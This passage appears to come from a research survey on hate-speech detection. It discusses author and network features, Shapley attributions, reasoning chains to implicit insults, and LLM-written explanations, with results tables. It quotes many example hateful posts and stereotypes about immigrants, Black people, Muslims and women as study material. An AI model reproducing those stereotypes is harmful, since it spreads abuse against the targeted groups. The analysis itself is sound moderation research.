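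A few prolific accounts also help explain the larger gains. Wiegand and colleagues counted the authors in Waseem and Hovy's collection and found that a single account had written 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier that recognises those three accounts can therefore find most of the abuse in the collection without using the content of the tweets. A classifier that sees only text can also learn an account's usual topics and phrases, but author data makes the account much easier to recognise. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-examined how researchers had validated two of the best-performing methods for Twitter and concluded that the field had overestimated its results.

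Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author in a dataset. Mishra and colleagues add that the dataset should include an author's harmless posts as well as the abusive ones, because otherwise a model learns to link the person with abuse. A developer cannot detect either problem from an F1 score and has to know how much the classifier relied on the author.

### Dividing a score between the text and the author

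Shapley values offer one way to measure this. Let N be the set of n features and v(S) the classifier's score when it receives only the features in S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins the features in S. The first bracket weights that change so that the result is the average over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

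With two features, the text and the author, there are only two orders and each counts for half. Suppose a classifier gives the bike post these hate scores:

| What the classifier receives | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Text only | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Author only | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Text and author | 0.91 | 0.91 |

For classifier A:

- φ(text) = ½ × (0.45 − 0) + ½ × (0.91 − 0.16) = 0.60
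- φ(author) = ½ × (0.16 − 0) + ½ × (0.91 − 0.45) = 0.31

The two values add up to the score of 0.91, which is a property of Shapley values in general. (A real classifier usually gives some score above zero even with no information, and the values then add up to the difference from that score.)

Classifier B has the same Shapley values, 0.60 and 0.31, but it adds 0.31 to the score because of who the author is, with or without the text as input. Classifier A adds little for the author alone and much more when the text is already suspicious, so it uses the author data mainly to interpret the words. Classifier A seems easier to defend to a user whose post it flagged. The user could tell which kind of classifier made the decision from the four scores in the table, but not from an explanation that reads "author: 0.31".

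Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation when there are many features. A post of 20 words plus two author features has 2²² combinations, or about 4.2 million, so SHAP estimates the values from a sample of them.

### The same sentence from three authors

In *Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection*, Mosca, Wich and Groh (2021) built two classifiers that differ only in their use of data about the tweet's author. The text model receives a list of the words in the tweet. The social model also receives the author's vocabulary (every word the author uses in the dataset) and a list of the other users who follow the author or whom the author follows. It processes the three inputs separately, joins the results, and chooses a label.

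| Dataset and class | Text model, F1 | Social model, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, racism | 0.711 | 0.735 |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 0.703 | 0.832 |
| Waseem and Hovy, neither | 0.881 | 0.907 |
| Waseem and Hovy, overall | 0.829 | 0.872 |
| Davidson, hate | 0.154 | 0.347 |
| Davidson, offensive | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Davidson, neither | 0.809 | 0.815 |
| Davidson, overall | 0.876 | 0.886 |

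On the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected, the overall score rose by one point, but the score for hate, the rarest class, doubled. The researchers think the overall gain was smaller there because they could recover less user data. Half of the 6,725 users had no link to anyone else in the dataset.

The test probably overstates how well the social model performs. The researchers split the tweets at random, so an author's tweets can fall in both the training set and the test set, and the vocabulary includes words from the test tweets. Few authors wrote the abusive tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data, so a vocabulary can nearly identify its author. When the researchers plotted how the vocabulary part of the model arranged the tweets, all the racist ones fell into one tight cluster. They took similar clustering in the follower data as partial support for homophily among racist users, but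 a single prolific account would produce the same pattern.

Mosca and colleagues then wrote a new sentence saying that Muslims and their god are the worst, and gave it to the social model three times, each time with a different author. They picked one author at random from those with racist tweets in the dataset, one from those with sexist tweets and one from those with no hateful tweets.

| Author's record | Probability that the sentence is racist |
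|---|---|
| Racist tweets | 64% |
| No hateful tweets | 19% |
| Sexist tweets | 12% |

The text model had given the same sentence 75%. The social model gave it a lower score even when the author had a record of racism, and failed to detect the hate for the other two authors.

The Shapley values show that the author features made the difference. Each word contributed about as much in all three cases, so the model had detected the hostile wording. The author features raised the score for the author with racist tweets and lowered it for the other two. For the author with sexist tweets, vocabulary accounted for most of the decrease. A developer who looked only at F1 would have preferred the social model on both datasets and would not have learned that it tends to miss a first offence.

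The researchers describe this as a new bias replacing an old one. Their text model scored the sentence about Muslims at 75% but a matching sentence about Black people at only 24%. The social model scored the second sentence at 55%, which classified it correctly. This is weak evidence that the social model is less biased, because changing the author can move its score by about 50 points. The demonstration uses only a couple of invented sentences and three authors, so it shows that such failures occur but not how often.

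Swapping the author reveals the problem without Shapley values and gives a reason that a user could understand: "The same post from an account with no record would have scored 19%." Shapley values are useful for finding which part of the author data is responsible.

### Text, timeline and network in one model

Wich (2022), in *Addressing Weak Points of Abusive Language Detection on Social Media*, a doctoral thesis, includes a 2021 study with Mosca and three other colleagues that extends this work to three datasets in two languages. The classifier has three parts:

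- DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reads the tweet and outputs one number per label.
- A list of 500 ones and zeros records which of the dataset's 500 most common terms appear in the author's other tweets.
- GraphSAGE, a graph network, summarises the author's connections in 32 numbers. It learns a rule for combining neighbours' data instead of a fixed embedding for each user, so it can also handle people who join later.

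A final layer turns these numbers into a label. Unlike Mosca and colleagues, the researchers kept all of an author's tweets on the same side of the split between training and test data, which makes it harder for the model to profit from recognising people. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Input | Davidson (English) | Waseem and Hovy (English) | Wich (German) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 76.1 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
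| Text and history | 75.5 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| Text and network | 76.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| All three | 76.5 | 82.7 | 90.8 |

The study concludes that author data helps, and that it helps more when the network is denser. Waseem and Hovy's data has the densest network and the largest gain, but that gain comes entirely from the history. Adding the network to the text raises the score by 0.1 points on each dataset, regardless of the network's density. The German result is also hard to interpret because a BERT model had assigned most of the labels, so a closely related model could reproduce them from the text with little need for other data.

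The researchers also averaged the attributions over each test set to see how much each part of the model mattered:

| Dataset | Text | History | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| Waseem and Hovy | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| Wich (German) | 95% | 4% | 1% |

The history's 35% share stood out, and the researchers traced it to four users who had written a large part of the dataset and nearly all of its abusive tweets. When they counted only tweets whose authors had network data, the share fell to 14%. Here the attributions would be useful to a developer because they pointed to a flaw in the data that had raised the F1 score.

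An author's history also tended to influence the classifier's decision more when the author had more tweets on record, with a correlation of about 0.5 on both English datasets.

The method estimates each feature's Shapley value by drawing 15 random sets of the other features and averaging how much adding the feature changes the score. Each of the other features seems to have a fixed 70% chance of being in a set, but exact Shapley values with two features require 50%. For classifier A above, this estimate would give the text 0.66 and the author 0.37, which add up to 1.03 instead of 0.91. The percentages in the table are therefore better read as a rough ranking than as exact shares.

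Attributions also depend on how "no author data" is defined. The researchers remove the network data by setting its 32 numbers to zero, which is also how the model represents a user without connections. The network's attribution is therefore measured relative to such a user, and it is always zero for authors who have no connections.

For single posts, the system breaks the attributions down further. In one example, the tweet tells someone that they are white, have never been near a real ghetto, and either are a "pig" or have one in the family. Annotators had labelled it hateful. Based on the text alone, the score slightly favoured "not hateful", although the word "white" contributed most towards "hateful". Adding the author's history and network changed the classification to hateful. One chart lists the terms in the author's earlier tweets that contributed most. Another groups the author's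 contacts into communities and shows how many "haters" each contains. In this dataset, a hater is anyone with at least one hateful tweet. Two communities raised the score and one lowered it.

The study presents this as a success because the classifier's decision matched the label. A user who received the explanation might disagree, since the same words from another account could have stayed up.

### When context protects people

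Information about the setting can also stop a classifier from flagging people who use a slur for themselves or joke within their own group. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2022) tested this on 39,811 Reddit comments containing a slur. In 553 of them, members of the targeted group have reclaimed the word. In one, a trans person uses a slur for themselves and adds that some of them are really cool.

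A BERT classifier given only the comment wrongly flagged 47.2% of the reclaimed uses. When it was also given the name of the subreddit (the forum where the comment appeared), it wrongly flagged 39.6%, about 42 fewer comments, and still correctly flagged 88% of the derogatory uses. The extra information changed only 6% of all decisions, and 56% of those changes were corrections. The gain is modest, but a subreddit's name is public and reveals less about a person than their contacts do. It is also easy to use in an explanation, because a moderator can see why a word means something different in a support forum.

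*Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale, 2021) reports a more dramatic result with network data. The researchers classified whole accounts, not single posts, in a graph of about 100,000 Twitter users linked by retweets. Annotators had labelled nearly 5,000 of these users, about 11% of them as hateful. To check for racial bias, the researchers used a dialect model to find users who were probably African-American, removed 32 after reading their tweets, and kept 136. Annotators had labelled 8 of these 136 as hateful.

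| Model | African-American users wrongly flagged | Other users wrongly flagged | F1, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, text and profile | 26 (20.3%) | 660 (14.8%) | 51.7 |
| The same with hand-made network features | 13 (10.2%) | 465 (10.5%) | 54.2 |
| GraphSAGE, strongest signal among neighbours | 5 (3.9%) | 680 (15.7%) | 53.4 |
| GraphSAGE, neighbours weighted by attention | 1 (0.7%) | 662 (15.3%) | 54.3 |
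| GraphSAGE, average of neighbours | 0 (0.0%) | 492 (11.1%) | 57.5 |

The researchers' explanation is that people often connect with others of the same race, so the model can use network data to interpret a word according to the community that uses it, without being given users' race.

The best model, which used network data, was right about 94.2% of the 136 users, so it made about eight errors. None of them was a false alarm, so it seems to have missed all eight users whom annotators had called hateful. The model without network data was 80.9% accurate, and its 26 errors were all false alarms, so it seems to have found all eight. The network model may have been more accurate because it understood the community's language better, but it may instead have learned that people in that part of the network are never hateful.

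Missing all eight is less bad than it sounds, because Ahmed and colleagues read the tweets and judged that four of the eight were not hateful and had been mislabeled by annotators who mistook features of African-American English for hate. But one of the other four had expressed hatred of LGBT people, and Twitter had suspended the account. Ahmed and colleagues urge caution because the group is small and they had to infer people's race from text.

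### Guilt by association and privacy

The same experiment shows that using contacts can lead a model to misclassify users who aren't hateful but have hateful neighbours. Among users whom the best GraphSAGE model wrongly classified as hateful, more than half had hateful neighbours, compared with 3% of those it correctly classified as not hateful. The wrongly flagged users also used more words from lists of hateful terms and wrote more negatively, so their contacts weren't the only reason they were flagged. Five of a sample of 20 turned out to be hateful users whom annotators had mislabelled. Still, fewer than half of the accounts the model flagged were labelled "hateful". The model would also have difficulty distinguishing a person who retweets extremists to argue with them from a supporter.

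An error of this kind also does more harm when the classifier judges a person rather than a post. Mishra and colleagues recommend using author data to judge posts but not users, because a platform might otherwise shut someone out even from conversations meant to repair the harm. Ahmed and colleagues argue for judging accounts because a small number of people produce much of the hate. They cite a study in which 6% of users sent half of the Islamophobic tweets.

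Privacy is a separate objection. Wich replies that the embeddings hold patterns and no personal data, and that the benefit of catching irony or implicit hate outweighs the intrusion. The first claim is doubtful, because Mishra and colleagues warn that published profiles could make people identifiable and expose their beliefs, and that more detailed profiles carry more risk. The second claim is weak at least for network data, which improve F1 by only 0.1 points.

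Explanations can also leak information. If Ana followed only Ben and a notice told her that her contacts had raised her score, she would learn how the platform rates Ben. Mishra and colleagues warn that people who notice a classifier is stricter with a certain community can report that community's harmless posts and expect some of them to come down.

Researchers are also losing the data needed to settle these questions. In Waseem and Hovy's collection, researchers in 2018 found about 400 authors without connections. Mosca and colleagues later found 927, because accounts and links had since disappeared. Wich could recover only 60% of the Davidson tweets. Ahmed and colleagues had to rely on older word embeddings because some users' original tweets were missing. Platforms hold the complete data, so outsiders can't easily check whether a platform's classifier relies on a few accounts or on people's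 contacts.

### The structure of a conversation

A classifier can also use the conversation around a post without looking up the author's past. *Conversation-Based Multimodal Abuse Detection Through Text and Graph Embeddings* (Cécillon, Labatut and Dufour, 2025) uses a graph of the French-language conversation around each message to be classified. The nodes are the participants, and the links record who exchanged messages with whom, how much, in which direction, and whether the exchange was positive or negative. Abusive authors tend to post more and draw more replies than others, which puts them at the centre of the graph.

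The best F-measure was 81.02 with text alone and 80.61 with conversation graphs alone, so the structure of a conversation was almost as informative as its words. Combining the two raised the score to 87.06, which suggests that each identifies abuse that the other misses. This is a stronger result for network data than Wich's study found with follower graphs.

Cécillon and colleagues compared the embeddings with hand-designed features, whose meaning is clear, to find out what the embeddings had picked up. This comparison helps a developer understand the method in general but doesn't explain why it flagged a particular message. An explanation for a moderator could be fairly simple, such as "this user wrote a third of the messages and most of the replies to them were hostile". The moderator would need to check it by reading the thread, because the same pattern might appear when a crowd attacks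 one person who keeps answering.

### No test on people

Neither Mosca and colleagues nor Wich showed their explanations to moderators or users. The thesis calls the charts meaningful and reasonable, but that is the judgement of the people who made them. No published experiment appears to have tested explanations based on an author's history or contacts.

In studies of other kinds of explanation, people tended to move towards whatever the explanation claimed, so explanations based on user data may also sway moderators. A moderator who reads "earlier posts: 0.22" learns that the author's earlier posts counted against the current one, but not what those posts said. The number is therefore poor evidence of intent, even though the main argument for using author data is that it provides such evidence. Showing two or three of the earlier posts would let the moderator judge whether the author was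 joking, but it could also prejudice the moderator against a harmless post. An experiment could measure this effect by showing moderators the same post with different histories, as Mosca and colleagues did with their model.

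## Multi-hop reasoning from the post to its offensive meaning

An elderly neighbour tells a girl that her piano playing has really improved lately. It sounds like a compliment, but the neighbour can know this only by hearing the piano from her own home, so she may mean that the girl plays too loudly. Zhang, Naradowsky and Miyao (2022), in *Rethinking Offensive Text Detection as a Multi-Hop Reasoning Problem*, use this example to argue that a classifier needs the inferences that connect a harmless-looking remark to an insult. A stereotype frame would give only the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues had people write down the steps so that a model or a moderator could check each one.

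### How people wrote the chains

Their dataset, SLIGHT, consists of imagined replies to statements people might make about themselves, such as "I eat lots of pancakes and syrup". Crowd workers chose one of three such statements, then wrote an implicitly offensive reply, an explicit insult with the same meaning, a harmless reply, and the reasoning steps from the implicit reply to the insult. SLIGHT excludes statements about ethnicity, gender and similar characteristics, so it covers personal insults rather than hate speech.

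For the pancakes, one worker wrote the reply "That can indeed give you extra energy" and the insult "You are fat". The chain runs roughly like this:

| Step | Statement | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pancakes and syrup can give you extra energy. | Adds the fact about the listener |
| 2 | You got extra energy from eating. | Rephrases |
| 3 | You eat too much. | Rephrases |
| 4 | You eat too much, which makes you fat. | Adds outside knowledge |
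| 5 | You are fat. | Rephrases |

Across the dataset, 59.6% of the steps rephrase, 21.5% add knowledge and 18.9% add the fact about the listener. Step 3 is labelled as rephrasing, which is supposed to preserve the meaning. But people can get energy from food without eating too much, so the step changes the meaning and may be the biggest leap in the chain.

The workers produced 2,657 examples. The researchers discarded those with steps that didn't fit any of the three kinds, which left 1,050. The chains have three to six steps, with an average of 4.84.

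### Scoring a chain hop by hop

An entailment model reads two sentences and estimates the probability that the first supports the second. "She sold her bike" strongly supports "She used to own a bike" but only weakly supports "She needed money". Zhang and colleagues used two such models, based on the encoders RoBERTa and DeBERTa, to score each hop from one statement to the next. They then multiplied the scores:

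E(chain) = E(s₀ → s₁) × E(s₁ → s₂) × … × E(s_{L−1} → s_L)

Here s₀ is the original remark, s_L is the explicit insult and L is the number of hops. The table applies this to the implicit version of the bike post, with invented probabilities.

| Hop | Statement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | More immigrants on our street. Lock up your bikes, they never buy their own. | – |
| 1 | Immigrants never buy their own bikes. | 0.95 |
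| 2 | Immigrants get their bikes without paying. | 0.80 |
| 3 | Immigrants steal bikes. | 0.30 |
| 4 | Immigrants are thieves. | 0.90 |

The chain scores 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.21. The third hop is weak because people can also borrow bikes or receive them as gifts. If adding the knowledge that people lock up bikes against thieves raises the third hop's score to 0.90, the chain scores 0.62.

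An ordinary classifier then scores the last statement. If it flags "Immigrants are thieves" with a probability of 0.90, the final score for the weaker chain is 0.18.

Multiplication also means that spelling out an argument more carefully, with more hops, can lower its score. Three hops at 0.90 each give 0.73, and five give 0.59.

### How much the chains helped

Five existing classifiers flagged 89.8% of the explicit insults on average, but only 10.7% of the implicit ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the classifiers seem to have received the reply without the fact about the listener. There is no reason to flag "That can indeed give you extra energy" without the information about the pancakes.

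The table compares these results with those of the chains, using the better entailment model, RoBERTa. "Knowledge" means the researchers added the fact a worker had used, such as "Eating too much can make people fat", to every statement before the step that needs it.

| Classifier and training data | Reply alone | Chain | Chain with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Twitter | 1.7% | 9.1% | 18.6% |
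| BERT, OffensEval | 15.9% | 10.7% | 21.9% |
| ALBERT, OffensEval | 9.7% | 10.2% | 20.8% |
| BERT, Toxicity | 14.8% | 11.1% | 22.7% |
| ALBERT, Toxicity | 11.4% | 10.5% | 21.5% |

Without the added knowledge, the chains do worse than three of the five classifiers. The paper calls all these figures accuracy, but those for the chains are the average chain score multiplied by the share of explicit insults that the classifier catches (for the first row, 11.5% × 79.0% = 9.1%). Only the first column gives the share of decisions that are correct, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

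The researchers also had the entailment model jump straight from the reply to the insult, which separates the effect of the chain from the effect of the knowledge:

| Average RoBERTa score | Without knowledge | With knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Straight from reply to insult | 7.6% | 15.0% |
| Through the chain | 11.5% | 23.5% |

Adding knowledge roughly doubles the score with or without a chain, while adding a chain raises it by about half. The overall averages may be too high. Judging by the average length, about four-fifths of the chains have five steps, and these score only 4.6% without knowledge, so the overall average for chains would be closer to 6% than 11.5%.

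All of the gain depends on human writing. People supplied the steps, the knowledge and the final insult, and even the direct jump uses their insult. A platform's system would have only the post and would have to find the rest. The experiment tests whether a model can follow a supplied argument, which is easier than finding one.

### Where outside knowledge comes in

The hop into the knowledge step is usually the weak one. In five-step chains, RoBERTa scores this hop at 23.0% on average and the next hop at 78.2%. Classifiers also flag more statements after the knowledge step (30–51%) than just before it (8–24%), partly because the step often contains the insult, as in "which makes you fat".

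Zhang and colleagues divide the knowledge into three types. Lexical knowledge concerns the meanings of words, for example that classic things are usually old. Commonsense knowledge includes facts, such as that salad is healthy. Folk knowledge is opinion that may be false, such as that smart people don't make mistakes. Stereotypes resemble folk knowledge, so a system that stored only facts would lack the premises that many abusive posts rely on.

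Researchers have tried to supply knowledge from databases, with mixed results. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected tweets from American hate groups and their followers and labelled the implicit hate. They matched words in each tweet to entries in Wikidata and ConceptNet, two databases of facts and everyday associations, and gave the matching entries to a BERT classifier as numbers. F1 fell from 70.4 to 69.9 with Wikidata and 69.3 with ConceptNet. In a sample of 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier had missed, only 11 depended on common sense about social norms. More depended on how the tweet framed a group (25), how its clauses related to each other (19) or idioms (17), and a list of facts helps little with those.

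Background facts matter when a post refers to an event. One tweet says not to worry because Charlottesville was just the beginning, which is recognizable as a threat only to people who know about the 2017 white supremacist rally there. Lin (2022), in *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, added the first two sentences of the Wikipedia article on each person, place or event that a tweet mentions. F1 for telling hateful tweets from others rose from 65% to 75%, but F1 for sorting implicit hate into six types fell from 52% to 41%. Some of the added facts were irrelevant. In a tweet about "Bernie bros", a hostile name for supporters of Bernie Sanders, the software missed the name and looked up "white males".

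The ten-point gain did not survive a later test with a stronger text encoder. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, compared several sources of background on the same collection of tweets:

| Background given to the classifier | Hateful or not, F1 | Six types, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, by Lin's method | 0.70 | 0.47 |
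| ConceptNet | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Written for each post by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Gemini had the whole post as input, so it could select relevant facts. The prompt did not mention hate speech, to keep Gemini from revealing the label, but it included a request for implicit meanings. Part of the small gain may therefore come from Gemini's interpretation of the post rather than from facts.

In *Tox-BART*, Yadav, Masud and colleagues (2024) gave a model that writes a post's implied stereotype either the 20 most relevant ConceptNet facts for each post, the 20 least relevant, or 20 random ones. On the hate-group tweets, the model's ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap, were 36.3, 35.9 and 37.2 respectively, compared with 17.7 without any facts. If random facts help as much as relevant ones, the model can't be reasoning from what the facts say. Two annotators who read a sample of the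 "relevant" facts found them almost useless for explaining the stereotype.

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* suggests looking up knowledge only for the posts that need it. It sorts posts into those with an obvious meaning, a hidden reference or missing context. A remark that the Atlantic is a big cup of bubble tea alludes to enslaved people thrown overboard, so the system prompts a language model to explain the reference. Background facts would only distract from a comment that a woman is "brave" to wear something, so the system infers the missing situation instead. It learns to predict each post's category from just 15 labelled posts.

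### A chain to almost any insult

One objection to this kind of reasoning is that a determined reader can connect almost any remark to an insult. In Zhang and colleagues' own example, someone says they go to a book club every week, and the other person replies, "Some places with free food, right?" They list three insults the listener might hear: you are poor, you are fat, or you are not sophisticated.

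A chain of reasoning to an offensive meaning can start just as easily from a reply that the dataset treats as harmless. For the fact about pancakes and syrup, that reply is "I love pancakes, too." A suspicious listener could reason from it to "You love pancakes", "You eat too many pancakes", "Eating too much makes you fat" and "You are fat". The leap to eating too much is no worse than the one in the real chain.

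Far-fetched hops should get low probabilities, but genuine chains also score low, so a threshold strict enough to reject the invented chains might reject most of the genuine ones too. Nobody can check this with SLIGHT, because the workers wrote no chains for the harmless replies. A fair test would be to have people write equally elaborate chains for those replies and check whether the entailment model scores them lower than the genuine ones. The model could also score the best innocent reading of each remark, such as that the neighbour enjoys the piano.

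A chain of reasoning, like an implied statement, is easier to defend as one listener's reading than as the speaker's meaning, and the paper presents its chains as listeners' readings. Such a reading could help the speaker understand a complaint, but it is a poor basis for removing a post.

Language models tend to over-interpret posts. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, found that LLaMA-2-7b and Mixtral-8x7b often flagged harmless statements that mention sensitive groups or topics, such as a news headline about vandals targeting the home of Black women. GPT-3.5 was more balanced. Asking for an explanation didn't necessarily make the problem worse, since LLaMA-2 was most balanced when it had to explain its answer. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) examines the same problem in GPT-4o, including on comments without offensive terms.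 Models that state the stereotype a post implies can also produce one that isn't there. Annotators recorded no stereotype for the post "Oh, you mean you're Chinese, right?", but Yadav and colleagues' model wrote that Asian people are not smart.

### Reconstructing the missing premise

A chain of reasoning is less likely to go off course if it has to supply only one missing premise. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for the premise that connects a reason to a claim, and speakers often leave it unstated. In the remark about not lowering standards to hire more women, the claim is that hiring more women would lower standards, and the warrant is that women are less qualified.

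Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024), in *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, asked two small language models, Llama 3 and Mistral, to state the warrant of a post and then decide whether the post was misogynous. A second prompt asked for the "implied assumptions" instead. The researchers tested the models on 1,120 Italian Facebook comments, collected by a woman who had been a target of misogyny herself, and 2,409 English posts, mostly from Sap and colleagues' corpus. All the posts are misogynous, so the test measures only recall and can't detect false alarms. A model that answered "yes" every time would have a perfect recall of 1.

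| Model | What it writes before the verdict | Italian recall | English recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Nothing | 0.738 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3 | Implied assumption | 0.480 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 | Claim and warrant | 0.725 | 0.594 |
| Mistral | Nothing | 0.259 | 0.416 |
| Mistral | Implied assumption | 0.461 | 0.685 |
| Mistral | Claim and warrant | 0.556 | 0.604 |

Reasoning appears to hurt Llama and help Mistral, but both effects are doubtful. Llama often refused to discuss the English posts, and the researchers counted each refusal as a miss. If refusals count as hits, its three English scores become 0.827, 0.914 and 0.841, and the loss disappears. Mistral's gain may come from the examples in the prompts. The verdict-only prompt had three misogynous and three harmless examples, while the reasoning prompts had only misogynous ones, which could have taught the model to answer "yes".

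The researchers then read 150 outputs in each language, from Llama in Italian and Mistral in English. Only 35% of the Italian warrants and about half of the English assumptions were correct. They sorted the errors into seven types:

| Error | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference, with no clearer cause | 42 | 34 |
| Didn't recognise a person the post mentions | 17 | 0 |
| Missed a metaphor | 14 | 1 |
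| Reversed the post's intention | 12 | 9 |
| Mistranslated the post | 10 | – |
| Missed sarcasm or irony | 2 | 26 |
| Correct premise, but verdict "not misogynous" | 3 | 4 |

Missing knowledge was the biggest problem in Italian. One comment about a singer says Pozzi was better, because she didn't sing but the job was the same. Moana Pozzi was a porn actress, but the model wrote that Pozzi was the better singer. The irony errors in English come from the many jokes in the data.

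The last row suggests that a correct premise nearly always led to the right verdict. But 37% of the correct English verdicts came with a wrong reason. The paper reports 100% for Italian, which conflicts with its own count of correct warrants.

Muti and colleagues also looked at posts that Llama classified correctly without reasoning but misclassified when it had to reason. One Italian comment calls someone a happy anorexic liar. Llama's written reasoning stated that anorexia affects both men and women, and it classified the comment as not misogynous. But the form of "anorexic" used in the Italian comment has a feminine ending, which shows that the comment is addressed to a woman. A moderator who knew Italian could find this mistake quickly because it appears in the written reasoning.

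## HARE and later models that write out their reasoning

People wrote SLIGHT's reasoning chains by hand, which kept the dataset to about a thousand examples. *HARE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to write the reasoning steps for thousands of posts, then trained much smaller models on the results, a technique known as distillation. Generating the explanations cost $40 for each version of the method.

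### From a terse annotation to written steps

The posts came from the stereotype-frame corpus SBIC and from the hate-group tweets that ElSherief and colleagues collected. In both, annotators had noted the target group and the implied statement. Yang and colleagues argue that these notes skip too many steps for a model to learn from. One SBIC joke is that white people own pets because they can't own people anymore, and the annotators recorded the implied statement that Black people are inferior and should be slaves. GPT-3.5's explanation adds the missing steps, which are that the joke generalises about white people, alludes to slavery and treats pets as a replacement for slaves.

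The method works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 receives a post and explains step by step whether it is offensive.
2. It receives the post again, together with its own explanation, and chooses a label.
3. If that label matches the annotators', the explanation goes into the training data. If not, the researchers keep only the annotators' label.
4. A smaller model learns to write the label and then the explanation.

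The researchers collected four explanations for each SBIC post and eight for each tweet. In the free version, Fr-HARE, GPT-3.5 gets only the post. The conditioned version, Co-HARE, adds the annotators' notes and asks how the post leads to the implied statement. For the post about the bikes, the prompt would include "immigrants" and "immigrants steal", so GPT-3.5 would only need to supply the steps between them and the post. The notes also almost reveal the label, because annotators wrote them only for offensive posts. Co-HARE uses the free prompt for harmless posts, which have no notes.

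The small model, like Sap and colleagues' GPT-2 model, writes its label before its explanation, so any gain in accuracy must come from training.

### What the explanations added

The table gives accuracy and F1 for Flan-T5 large, one of five small models in the study. For the last two columns, the researchers trained it on SBIC and tested it on other datasets. DynaHate consists of posts that people wrote to fool classifiers.

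| Training | SBIC | Hate-group tweets | HateXplain (unseen) | DynaHate (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 81.7 / 82.8 | 78.4 / 72.9 | 64.4 / 74.2 | 64.4 / 67.4 |
| Labels and annotators' notes | 83.5 / 83.7 | 80.1 / 73.1 | 68.8 / 74.5 | 64.7 / 67.4 |
| Fr-HARE | 85.2 / 86.2 | 80.5 / 74.6 | 70.7 / 78.9 | 68.1 / 75.2 |
| Co-HARE | 84.9 / 85.6 | 81.5 / 76.7 | 71.6 / 78.5 | 70.0 / 75.0 |

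The annotators' notes raised F1 by less than a point on the first two datasets, while the better version of HARE raised it by three to four. All five small models improved over training on labels alone. Some of the gain may come from the extra training text, since HARE pairs each post with several explanations. The paper also doesn't report how much the scores varied between runs.

On DynaHate, much of the improvement comes from flagging more posts. It follows from the accuracy and F1 scores that, out of every 100 posts, Fr-HARE catches about 11 more hateful ones than the model trained on labels but also wrongly flags about 8 more harmless ones. Co-HARE has a better balance, catching 8 more hateful posts and wrongly flagging 3 more harmless ones. On HateXplain, both versions reduce false alarms from a very high level, but even Co-HARE flags about half of the normal posts if the test set has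 the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. Both versions flagged a mild joke about Alzheimer's disease that annotators considered harmless. Co-HARE also flagged a joke in which a grandfather's last words tell someone to stop shaking the ladder and end with a vulgar word for the female genitals. Its explanation was that the post implies women are weak and need men to control them.

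Step 3 of the method may contribute to the problem. When GPT-3.5 flags a harmless post, this step removes its explanation from the training data, so the small model is trained on few arguments for why a suspicious-looking post is acceptable. The small model also learns from these cases that a label doesn't need an explanation. In several of the paper's examples, the output is just "Not offensive".

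### Events and people the model doesn't know

One SBIC post refers to a shooting. It says that David Katz was eliminated from a Madden video game tournament and decided to eliminate the competition "from IRL" (in real life). Neither version identified the event, and both classified the post as harmless. Co-HARE's explanation wrongly described "IRL" as a reality show. Yang and colleagues see this as a limit of distillation, because a small model can learn the form of GPT-3.5's explanations without acquiring the knowledge behind them.

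Some explanations for correct verdicts are just as wrong. A racist post misspells the name of the philosopher Nietzsche and credits him with a theory about killing off the weak. Fr-HARE's explanation describes him as known for his role in the Holocaust, and Co-HARE's describes him as a prominent figure in the American Revolution. The paper lists this post among the method's successes because both versions labelled it offensive. A moderator might well notice the mistake and distrust the rest of the explanation, or might miss it and repeat it in a notice to the user.

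The evidence that HARE's explanations are better than earlier ones comes from GPT-4, which graded explanations for 50 hateful posts that every method had labelled correctly. No people rated them. The paper acknowledges that GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, and HARE's explanations are far longer than earlier ones such as "women are weak". The sample also excludes misclassified posts, where a persuasive explanation would do the most harm.

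### HateCOT and training across datasets

A model trained on one dataset learns that dataset's definition of hate. In *HateCOT*, Nghiem and Daumé (2024) tried to make models more adaptable by combining posts from eight datasets, each with its own labels and definitions. They gave GPT-3.5 each post with the definitions, the annotators' notes and the correct label, and had it write a short argument for that label. This produced 52,137 examples with explanations.

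This design avoids discarding explanations, but GPT-3.5 will also write reasons supporting an annotator's mistaken label. Wang and colleagues had already found that GPT-3 could write persuasive reasons for either label.

In small trials, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, did better when the examples had equal numbers of harmless and offensive posts. Its average F1 on three test sets was 0.643 with that mix and 0.503 with four offensive posts for every harmless one. Three explanations per post worked slightly better than one or two, but a fourth made the results worse.

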